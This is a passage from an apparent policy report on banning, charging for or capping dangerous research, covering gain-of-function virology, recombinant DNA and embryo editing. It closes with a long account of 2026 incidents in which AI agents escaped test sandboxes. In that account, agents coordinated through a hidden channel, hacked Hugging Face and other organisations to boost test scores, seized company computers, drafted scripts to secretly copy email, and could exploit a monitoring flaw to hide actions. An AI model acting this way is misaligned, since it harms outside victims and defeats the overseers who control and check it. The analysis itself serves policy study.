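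Most prohibitions miss some of the people legislators most want to stop. A scientist who ignores colleagues' warnings is unlikely to join a voluntary moratorium, and a funding pause doesn't stop a company that pays for its own research. An injunction binds only the companies that someone has sued. A criminal ban covers everyone in the country, but the authorities can enforce it only if they find out about the work, and a laboratory abroad can carry on.

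### The case for prohibition

Supporters of prohibition point out that a pandemic is irreversible, since damages cannot bring back the dead and nobody can recall a published method for making a virus. Liability can still make people careful when money cannot repair the harm, and legislators allow driving even though fatal crashes are irreversible too. Irreversibility matters more when a single accident could kill many people before anyone can learn from it. Carmakers and courts can use the lessons of one crash to make the next million journeys safer, whereas the first laboratory-made pandemic could kill hundreds of millions of people.

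Nobody could pay for such a disaster, which is a strong argument against relying on liability alone but a weaker one against an annual charge that the laboratory pays in advance.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described in 2016 how a single laboratory could cause a catastrophe even if none is reckless. Suppose ten laboratories could each make a dangerous virus, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the experiment is worth the risk. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 65 per cent. The threat of damages does little to stop the laboratory that most underestimates the danger. This argument supports only a ban that covers every laboratory, because a funding ban that stops nine careful laboratories but not a privately funded tenth achieves very little.

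Nobody knows how likely risky research is to cause harm, so a charge on it could be far too high or far too low. Supporters of a ban conclude that forbidding the work is safer than guessing the right charge. However, officials who cannot estimate the risk will also struggle to decide which experiments to forbid.

### When a limit works better than a charge

Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) compares two ways to regulate a harmful activity, charging for each unit of it and fixing how much of it takes place. With perfect information, both give the same result. In practice, the regulator does not know exactly what the activity is worth to the people doing it. They may respond to a charge by doing more or less of it than the regulator expected, while a limit makes the amount certain but may forbid work that was worth its risk.

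Suppose each further experiment is worth c less than the one before and adds d more expected harm than the one before. Let σ² be the variance of the regulator's error about what experiments are worth. The expected advantage of a charge over a limit is then

σ²(c − d) / 2c².

A charge on each experiment is better than a limit on their number if the value of further experiments falls faster than their harm rises, and a limit is better if the harm rises faster. In an invented example, officials think ten experiments a year is the right number because they estimate that the tenth is worth $10m and causes $10m of expected harm. The value of each further experiment falls by $1m. Officials have underestimated the value of each experiment by $3m, so with a charge of $10m researchers carry out thirteen. If every experiment causes the same $10m of harm, society gains about $4.5m from the three extra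 ones. If the harm instead rises by $4m with each further experiment, society loses about $13.5m from the extra three, and a limit of ten would have been better.

Laboratory escapes look more like the first case, because twice as many laboratories doing the same work have about twice the chance of an escape, so the expected harm per experiment stays roughly constant. Weitzman's result also weakens the argument from unknown odds. A regulator who misjudges the harm will set the wrong charge or the wrong limit, and the expected loss is the same either way unless errors about the harm are linked to errors about the research's value.

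A cap is better than a charge where harm rises suddenly. If an AI model above some level of ability could escape its developer's control, a company might go past that level if the charge were slightly too low, while a cap would stop it short. To set the cap, officials would need a rough idea of where the danger begins.

Misuse of published results does not fit the formula, because the first published recipe for a virus may do nearly all the harm, in which case halving the number of recipes would achieve little. If such a recipe is dangerous enough, the sensible policy is a total ban on the small class of experiments that would produce one.

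### The case against

A ban on a class of research needs a boundary, and there is no clear one in biology. Virologists often adapt a virus to mice to test a treatment, and this changes which animals it can infect. Drug developers grow resistant viruses to find out how quickly a new drug will stop working. A ban on changing a virus's hosts or making it resistant could cover both. A university that is unsure where the boundary lies may stop harmless work as well.

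A ban also stops valuable experiments, whereas a charge would let a laboratory with an exceptionally useful project pay and proceed. A ban may also push the work abroad. Outbreaks can cross borders, so moving an experiment from Wisconsin to a country with weaker inspections could increase the danger to people in Wisconsin.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The best-known scientific moratorium began in 1974, soon after molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium. Some colleagues feared the bacteria might spread cancer. In July, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could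 multiply in bacteria.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed to restart most of the work, with stricter containment for more dangerous experiments. Containment included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. They kept the most dangerous experiments on hold. NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them as scientists found less danger than they had feared. By 1978 researchers had used modified bacteria to make human insulin.

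The moratorium restricted a few named experiments for seven months and led to rules that remain in use, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace them and reduce the administrative burden on low-risk work. Nobody can say whether the moratorium prevented an accident. Berg doubted that others could repeat it everywhere. In 2008 he wrote that publicly funded scientists should act early, because it would be too late once companies dominated a field.

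### The dispute over gain-of-function research

Influenza researchers tried a similar pause in January 2012, after Fouchier's ferret experiments and comparable ones by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. Thirty-nine scientists, including both men, promised to stop such work for sixty days, but the pause lasted a year. In that time, an American advisory board that had wanted to keep the methods secret changed its mind, and journals published both papers. The scientists declared the pause over in January 2013, saying it had served its purpose.

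The pause gave governments time to review their rules, but the people who wanted to resume the work also judged when it was safe. The pause did little to prevent misuse, because anybody could read the methods by the time it ended.

The US government ordered the next halt. In the summer of 2014, the CDC mistakenly sent live anthrax to laboratories not equipped for it, and a scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on NIH's campus. In October, the White House paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals, although neither accident had involved such experiments. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily.

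NIH initially stopped 21 projects. It later exempted ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of these aimed to produce infected animals for testing treatments. The other eleven had to wait until December 2017, when the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A panel of officials approved H5N1 projects by Kawaoka and Fouchier in 2018, but the public learned of this from the journal *Science* the following year.

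Officials had therefore stopped almost twice as many projects as they eventually thought necessary. The exemptions limited the damage, but they depended on honest reporting. During the pause, NIH let EcoHealth Alliance continue its coronavirus research under the condition about faster-growing viruses. That condition later led to the dispute over EcoHealth's missing report. No study has measured whether the pause reduced accidents, and an effect would be hard to detect with so few projects.

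### Stem cells and edited embryos

Economists have measured how research changed after President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research in August 2001. He limited the funding to work on existing cell lines, because making new ones destroys embryos. Work with private or state money remained lawful.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) studied how the 2001 limits on US federal funding affected human embryonic stem cell research. They counted papers that built on the field's first discoveries. To estimate what American output would have been without the limits, they compared it with foreign output and with work on RNA interference, another young field that had no such limits. American output fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, mainly through scientists at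 elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners.

The restriction slowed the field without halting it, and changed who did the work. That may have satisfied Bush, who objected to public money paying for the destruction of embryos. The same result would be poor for a ban meant to prevent a pandemic, since a virus made with private money or by a foreign partner is just as dangerous. The best-funded laboratories may also be the safest, in which case concentrating the work there would help, but the study did not examine safety.

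Criminal penalties can apply to privately funded work. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade implanting such embryos, but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted him of practising medicine illegally, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3m yuan. China then made implanting edited embryos a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

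The guidelines did not stop He Jiankui, and he was convicted only after the children were born. Still, a scientist who has few assets and expects to become famous has more to fear from prison than from paying damages. The threat of prison works best where a violation is easy to recognise, and an edited child is easier to recognise than a virus with a "substantial risk" of becoming more transmissible.

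### The American policy of July 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The permanent rules followed on 20 July 2026. They prohibit federal funding for an experiment that could have serious consequences for society and that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's normal molecules;
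- disrupting immunity to it or weakening a vaccine;
- making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect;
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

The influenza experiment in the opening example falls under the fourth outcome, so no federal agency could fund it. Earlier policies relied on lists of organisms, which are clear but miss anything new.

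A second category, "potential" dangerous research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes. Agencies can fund it only after a single independent body has reviewed it, normally within 90 days. The researchers must show how they will keep the project from becoming prohibited research, so better containment alone is not enough. The U.S. Government places work in this category if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", and prohibits work with a "substantial risk" of it, but gives no figure for either. A virologist who thinks an experiment has a 5 per cent chance of making a virus more transmissible therefore cannot tell whether to apply for a review or abandon the idea.

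The policy has exceptions. It does not prohibit research done purely on computers, such as designing a new virus with an AI model, unless the research involves a foreign country or institution that the government considers a concern. During a declared emergency, or for national security, officials can ask for a review within 30 days.

#### A ban that relies on accountability

Officials cannot watch every laboratory, so the policy depends on scientists to classify their own work. The lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal falls into either category. The university must certify that statement and set up a committee of at least five experts to assess potential cases. Funding agencies then check the statements for proposals they are considering. Each year, the review body may randomly audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that place a proposal in neither category.

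A laboratory can lose its current federal funding and up to five years of future funding over a false statement. Grant agreements must also state that compliance matters to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue an institution under the False Claims Act.

How well this deters dishonesty depends on how many statements the body audits, since it may audit up to 25 per cent but has no required minimum. Suppose a laboratory receives $2m a year in federal grants and considers lying to keep a project worth $500,000. Five years without grants would cost it $10m. If officials audited a quarter of all statements and caught every lie in them, the expected loss would be $2.5m, far more than the project is worth. If they audited 2 per cent, the expected loss would be only $200,000, and the laboratory would profit from lying unless someone else discovered it.

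The policy could discourage researchers from reporting honest mistakes. A researcher whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definition must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours, which is sensible, but the policy also threatens penalties for failing to recognise such a result. A scientist who realises only in March what her January data meant would therefore have to admit a possible violation to report it. The policy would be safer if it protected late but honest reports, as aviation does.

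The policy largely does not cover privately funded research. A university that receives federal life sciences money must report once a year any risky work that others pay for, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. Organisations without federal funding need not report anything, though ignoring the policy might count against them if they later apply for federal money. The government admits that a full ban would require legislation, and has assigned the question to a working group.

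#### Scientists' reactions and progress so far

Scientists disagree about whether the policy is too broad. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the prohibition of experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He also approves of case-by-case review for doubtful projects, because no list can anticipate everything biologists might do. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for tighter controls.

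Ian Lipkin, an epidemiologist, and Baruch Fischhoff, who studies decisions about risk, criticised the policy in the *Baltimore Sun* in August, arguing that gain-of-function research is essential to detecting, preventing and treating diseases that could become pandemics. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson replies that they confuse ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a test, drug or vaccine.

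Researchers used coronaviruses adapted to mice to test the drug remdesivir before the Covid-19 pandemic, which partly answers Wain-Hobson. But adapting a virus to mice may make it less dangerous to people, so he could reasonably reply that such work was never in dispute. The example is better evidence that the scope of a pause should be defined carefully than that the riskiest experiments are valuable.

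RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for the prohibited category. Wain-Hobson is right that a fixed list will miss new dangers, but published criteria would let most researchers classify their work without a review, so reviewers could concentrate on unfamiliar cases. The suspensions that *Nature* reported in 2025 show the need for such criteria. NIH had suspended dozens of pathogen studies under the president's order, including some on tuberculosis, which few people had in mind when they debated the influenza experiments on ferrets.

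Projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous are to stay paused until the new system is running, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The review body was due by 18 October, and guidance for universities was due by 17 November. Universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees. Any delay lengthens the pause for harmless projects as well as dangerous ones, so slow officials could broaden a narrow ban.

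### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

AI has also had open letters like Berg's. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading developer stopped. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that developing it would be safe and the public strongly supported doing so.

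Berg's group named two types of experiment that any biologist could recognize before starting one, but nobody can say in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. The law could instead limit the computing power used in training, which is easier to measure, but better methods might produce a dangerous model below the limit. The prohibition might also never end, because the conditions for ending it are so demanding. Its supporters would say this is right if the alternative is extinction, and whether they are correct depends on the same disputed odds of extinction.

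Competitors who agree to produce less may break competition law, an obstacle to voluntary moratoria among companies that Berg did not face. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development. A company that pauses alone, as some did after the incidents of 2026, avoids this problem but may fall behind its rivals. A statute that applied to every developer would solve both problems.

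### Asking courts to halt AI development

Congress has passed no such statute, so states and campaigners have turned to the courts. They seek to stop future work, unlike the plaintiffs in the lawsuits over deaths and injuries.

Florida acted first, asking on 28 September for a temporary injunction in the case it had begun against OpenAI and Altman in June. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent safeguards and approval while the case continued. It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from misrepresenting the product's safety.

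Florida relies heavily on statements from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It argues that the company has in effect endorsed the order because Altman has called for slower development, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. The argument is weak, because a chief executive who wants the whole industry to slow down has not agreed that his company should stop while its competitors continue. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted policies covering every developer.

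Besides money, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October want a court order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Nobody has a reliable test for this, so the order would effectively be a ban until someone invented such a test and a judge accepted it.

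#### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. According to Nagle in *Just the Docs*, they want the court to bar the companies from building or deploying systems more capable than their best current ones, and from letting AI direct AI research by itself. Such an order would set a limit on quantity, in Weitzman's sense, at the capability level the companies had reached on the day of the lawsuit.

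The groups bring a single claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people who have lost money or property ask a court to stop unlawful or unfair business practices but does not let them collect damages. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful: recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI; the pursuit of general or superhuman intelligence; and the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers and systems that can escape control. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or with people's use of their property.

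*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, cites as evidence break-ins by AI agents and warnings by the companies' leaders. The warnings include Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI will go very badly, and Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable losses. If such admissions help to win an injunction, lawyers for other companies will advise their clients to admit less. A duty to disclose dangers, with penalties for hiding them, would partly counteract this.

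#### The obstacles

The nonprofits must first show that they have lost something themselves. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy, so the nonprofits may be able to meet this requirement.

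Proving that a catastrophe is likely enough to justify an injunction will be much harder. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports lawyers' doubts about suing before a disaster happens. The break-ins that did happen are better evidence for an order to prevent break-ins than for one to prevent extinction. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, adds that the complaint tends to treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Engineers cannot predict everything about an aircraft either, yet regulators let it fly once they have tested and limited the risks. However, AI models do not have to pass equivalent tests, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

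The companies can also argue that this decision belongs to legislators. California courts sometimes refuse to use the Unfair Competition Law to decide complicated economic policy questions, and they will not forbid conduct that another statute clearly permits. SB 53's rules for frontier developers would make little sense if developing frontier models were already unlawful. The nonprofits can answer that regulating an activity does not make every way of carrying it out lawful. Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, which may make judges more willing to wait for a statute.

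Another difficulty with Florida's motion is that a judge in rural Florida would be controlling research done in California for customers around the world. In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General describes OpenAI Global as a Delaware company based in San Francisco. Courts can sometimes order a defendant to change what it does elsewhere, but an order about the product OpenAI offers to children in Florida would be much easier to justify.

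A plaintiff who won a ban on "more capable" models would still depend on accountability, because to enforce it a court would need someone to define capability, test unreleased systems and inspect the companies' computers. If a new model wrote better software than the old one but gave worse medical advice, the parties would argue over whether it broke the order. A judge could more easily enforce a narrower injunction, such as one forbidding companies to test agents on networks with an outside connection. The break-ins directly support such an order, and an inspector could check whether a company was obeying it.

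No court had granted any of these requests by mid-November. Hindustan Times, citing court records, reported that Florida's motion was still pending on 12 November. The next day, Bot Mutiny found no ruling in the nonprofits' case and no response from the defendants.

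## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and the companies' response

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, much as the agent in the opening example broke into the billing firm. Both companies then stopped some of their work, although no court or regulator had ordered them to. Their response is the best available evidence of how AI developers act when outsiders learn of such accidents and no law forbids the work.

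### The break-ins

In July, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. A later court complaint, summarised in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), says the company ran the tests without the software meant to stop high-risk hacking. About 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which stores AI models and data for other developers, to get data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI had deliberately made some of the tasks impossible, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* (2026).

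The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and admitted responsibility two days later. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says in Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control* that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

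Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of trouble. The complaint that Constantin describes also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. That attack came to light only after July.

Another target was an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI* notes that the Australian incident was missing from six reports that OpenAI published in September. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) says those reports were the first under a new disclosure framework. In October the company disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses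 four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations. The Anadolu Agency reported that the break-ins happened in misconfigured tests going back to April, and that a malicious software package made by one model ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* says Britain's AI Security Institute found 19 instances in which an Anthropic or OpenAI model attempted an attack. OpenAI's spokesman says every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem.

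### Who was harmed and who paid

The known harm to Hugging Face was modest. Profile.ru reports that the agents reached a limited set of data and several accounts. Hugging Face still had a better claim than most victims described so far, because it knew which company was responsible, and that company had admitted it and could afford to pay.

Hugging Face did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said a company of about 200 people had neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that he instead asked OpenAI for full records of what the agents had done and $100m of computing power. The computing power was to develop better defences against such attacks, so it would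 have compensated Hugging Face only indirectly. In early August Delangue said only that the two companies were having good talks, and news reports on the lawsuits that followed mention no payment.

The first lawsuit over the breach came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit that the agents had not attacked. LASST sued on 29 September, asking a court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without authorisation. It seeks no damages. LASST says it was harmed because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. It also relies on the new Californian law that stops a company from blaming its AI for acting alone. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

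LASST's request is far narrower than requests to halt AI development. California already forbids unauthorised access to computers, so the order it seeks would mainly add the threat of punishment for contempt of court if another agent escaped.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He calls it one of 80 known incidents and the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

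The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $200,000. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4m and $15m on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The penalties could be much larger if the court counted a separate violation for each customer who read a misleading promise about safety. Neither the penalties nor any profits OpenAI had to surrender would automatically go to Hugging Face.

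### Pressures and responses by date

| 2026 | Pressure on the companies | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 16–21 July | Hugging Face announces the attack and reports it to law enforcement | OpenAI shuts down a training service, then admits responsibility |
| 30 July–18 August | Press coverage of break-ins by both companies' agents | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause and keeps its largest run on hold |
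| 26–31 August | Reports on the breach describe missed warnings | OpenAI restarts its largest run; Anthropic announces pauses of its own |
| 1–12 September | An Anthropic researcher resigns in protest; a senator opens an inquiry | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 17–25 September | News of further incidents, some involving US government websites | OpenAI pauses again on 20 September and announces it on 25 September |
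| 28–30 September | Florida seeks an injunction; LASST sues; a federal inquiry becomes public | The press learns that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October | Eight states sue OpenAI; Anthropic files for its share sale | OpenAI resumes training on 1 October and announces it on 23 October |
| November | Four nonprofits and California sue | Altman describes moving engineers to security work |
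| Early December | The lawsuits continue | OpenAI widens access to Astra |

OpenAI first responded on 20 July, when it shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In August the company disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

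Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, although he did not think the whole industry needed to slow down.

OpenAI's second pause began after an agent in training used a configuration error to reach a public chatbot. The pause lasted 11 days and covered training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that the company had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

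### Why the companies acted

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's first pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI later said the pause fulfilled its promise to slow down or stop when it could not make a system safe enough. It mentioned neither lawsuits nor politicians, but a company that expects to be sued has good reason not to say that it paused because it feared a lawsuit.

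The first pause came before any lawsuit over the breach and before Senator Josh Hawley opened his inquiry in September, so it was not a response to either. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into the industry became public only on 30 September, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. The breach therefore did not prompt that inquiry, though the companies may have felt pressure from it before it became public. OpenAI could still have paused because it expected lawsuits and inquiries, and liability is meant to deter through that expectation.

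Florida's motion did not cause the second pause either, since OpenAI announced the pause on a Friday and Florida filed the following Monday, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI then cited the pause in its reply and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards in place". It resumed training three days later, so any effect the motion had on the length of the pause was too small to keep training stopped for another week.

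OpenAI began the second pause on 20 September but announced it only on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. Publicity may have influenced the timing, since the announcement gave reporters something reassuring to add to a damaging story.

Some of the pressure came from inside the companies, as it seems to have in the workplaces Johnson studied. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, said both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to WLRN. Tom's Hardware reports that Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic loss of control and did not think the company was on course to reduce it enough. But both men spoke after the first pause, so their statements cannot have caused it.

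Planned share sales gave the companies another reason to look careful. Anthropic filed for its sale in October, and Bloomberg reported in late September that OpenAI was seeking at least $30bn from investors. These plans could also have discouraged caution, since investors pay for growth and a long pause would have threatened it.

The best evidence of what would have happened without exposure comes from the months before July. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems in May, and the company had missed or ignored warnings that its models were breaking out of their test environments, but it announced no pause then. Anthropic's break-ins went back to April, but the company found them only after OpenAI's admission led it to check its own records. Hugging Face's announcement therefore probably led, within two weeks, to the discovery of accidents at a company uninvolved in the original attack.

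The comparison is imperfect because the July attack was also more alarming in itself. OpenAI would surely have shut down the compromised training service even if nobody outside had known, since the agents had taken over its own computers. It had less to gain from warning the victims. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any organisation it warned might bring a claim against it, so a company that nobody was watching would have been less likely to send the warnings.

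### Whether research became safer

OpenAI spent heavily on precautions. It isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and began monitoring every training run and evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of a serious alarm. The company estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used by the models it covers. If the computing for those models cost a hypothetical $1bn a year, the monitoring would add $200m, a thousand times the $200,000 in penalties calculated above.

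Altman also says OpenAI moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He described the move as an immediate response to the breach and as the company's first "security sprint", a term that suggests at least some of the engineers will return to product work.

The new precautions did not stop every escape. The agent that reached a public chatbot in September did so a month after OpenAI had described its stronger controls. During the pause that followed, the company had teams of agents attack its defences, and some agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, separately found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its main safeguards,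 but the two organisations had not verified the fixes when the company announced that training had resumed.

OpenAI's response also shows signs of improvement. In July it noticed the problem six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. In September, according to the dates it gave, it stopped the affected work on the same day as the escape. Two incidents are too few to establish a trend, and the second was much simpler.

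The number of incidents is a poor measure of safety here, because OpenAI was searching old records and publishing what it found. Some disclosures concern attempts that did no harm. In November, for example, the company described an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email but never ran them, according to Hindustan Times.

### Whether development slowed

The two pauses at OpenAI lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all work. OpenAI said the first was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". The company says the new security requirements delayed frontier research, and staff had to move many projects to safer systems before restarting them.

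The companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after announcing its pauses and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. By early December it was opening Astra to more developers and businesses, and a newer model, Sol 6.2, was also available, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of lost output, and OpenAI's own tests suggest that it was risky to release.

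The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The earlier trend was about 14 points a year, so there was no visible slowdown. But OpenAI had done much of the work on Astra before the pauses. Their effect on later models would also be hard to detect with the index. If progress runs at 15 points a year, a complete stop for 25 days would lose about one point.

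OpenAI's customers do not seem to have left. Press reports put the company's annualised revenue at more than $40bn in mid-August and near $70bn at the end of September. The second figure comes from unnamed sources and may not be comparable with the first. The release of Astra could also account for part of any increase. Still, these reports are hard to reconcile with a large loss of business. Like the polluters whose share prices economists studied, OpenAI had mostly harmed people who were not its customers.

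The response was moderating by this report's test, because the companies took more care, OpenAI dropped at least one risky release, and most of their work continued. This judgement is based on what the companies spent and changed, because the figures that would show whether there were fewer escapes are not public.

### Exposure without a ban, or pauses on the companies' own terms

One reading is that public exposure worked as a restraint. OpenAI stopped the affected training within days of the attack becoming public, whereas the first lawsuit over the breach came ten weeks after the company admitted it. The consequences fell mainly on the company that had caused the accident, and researchers elsewhere could continue their work. Nobody had to define superintelligence or decide which models were too capable.

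Altman defends a version of this approach, which he calls iterative deployment. According to Infobae, he argues that some risks emerge only when people use a system in the real world, so gradual release is the only known way to make AI safe. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, adds that it would be more frightening to finish a powerful system in isolation and then switch it on. This is a reasonable argument for releasing models in stages, but it does not excuse the July attack, which came from a test that was supposed to be isolated from the outside world.

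Critics point out that the companies set the terms of every pause. OpenAI decided which work to stop, what counted as enough evidence of safety and when to tell the public. It announced the end of its second pause 22 days after resuming the work. It could drop its new precautions if they became too expensive or if a competitor gained ground. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's first pause with faster development at Meta. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported that Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk have all voiced support for an industry-wide slowdown. None had taken place by early December.

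Both readings fit the dates. Public exposure quickly led these companies to take expensive precautions, so a ban is not the only thing that can change their behaviour. But exposure worked because Hugging Face noticed the intruders and announced the attack. The same companies had overlooked or failed to act on earlier break-ins when no outsiders were asking about them. An 11-day pause would also be far too short if the underlying problem took years to solve.

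California's lawsuit could make some of the improvements harder to reverse if a judge ordered OpenAI to keep them. OpenAI says it already isolates its riskier tests and monitors its agents, so it would struggle to argue that such an order was impractical.
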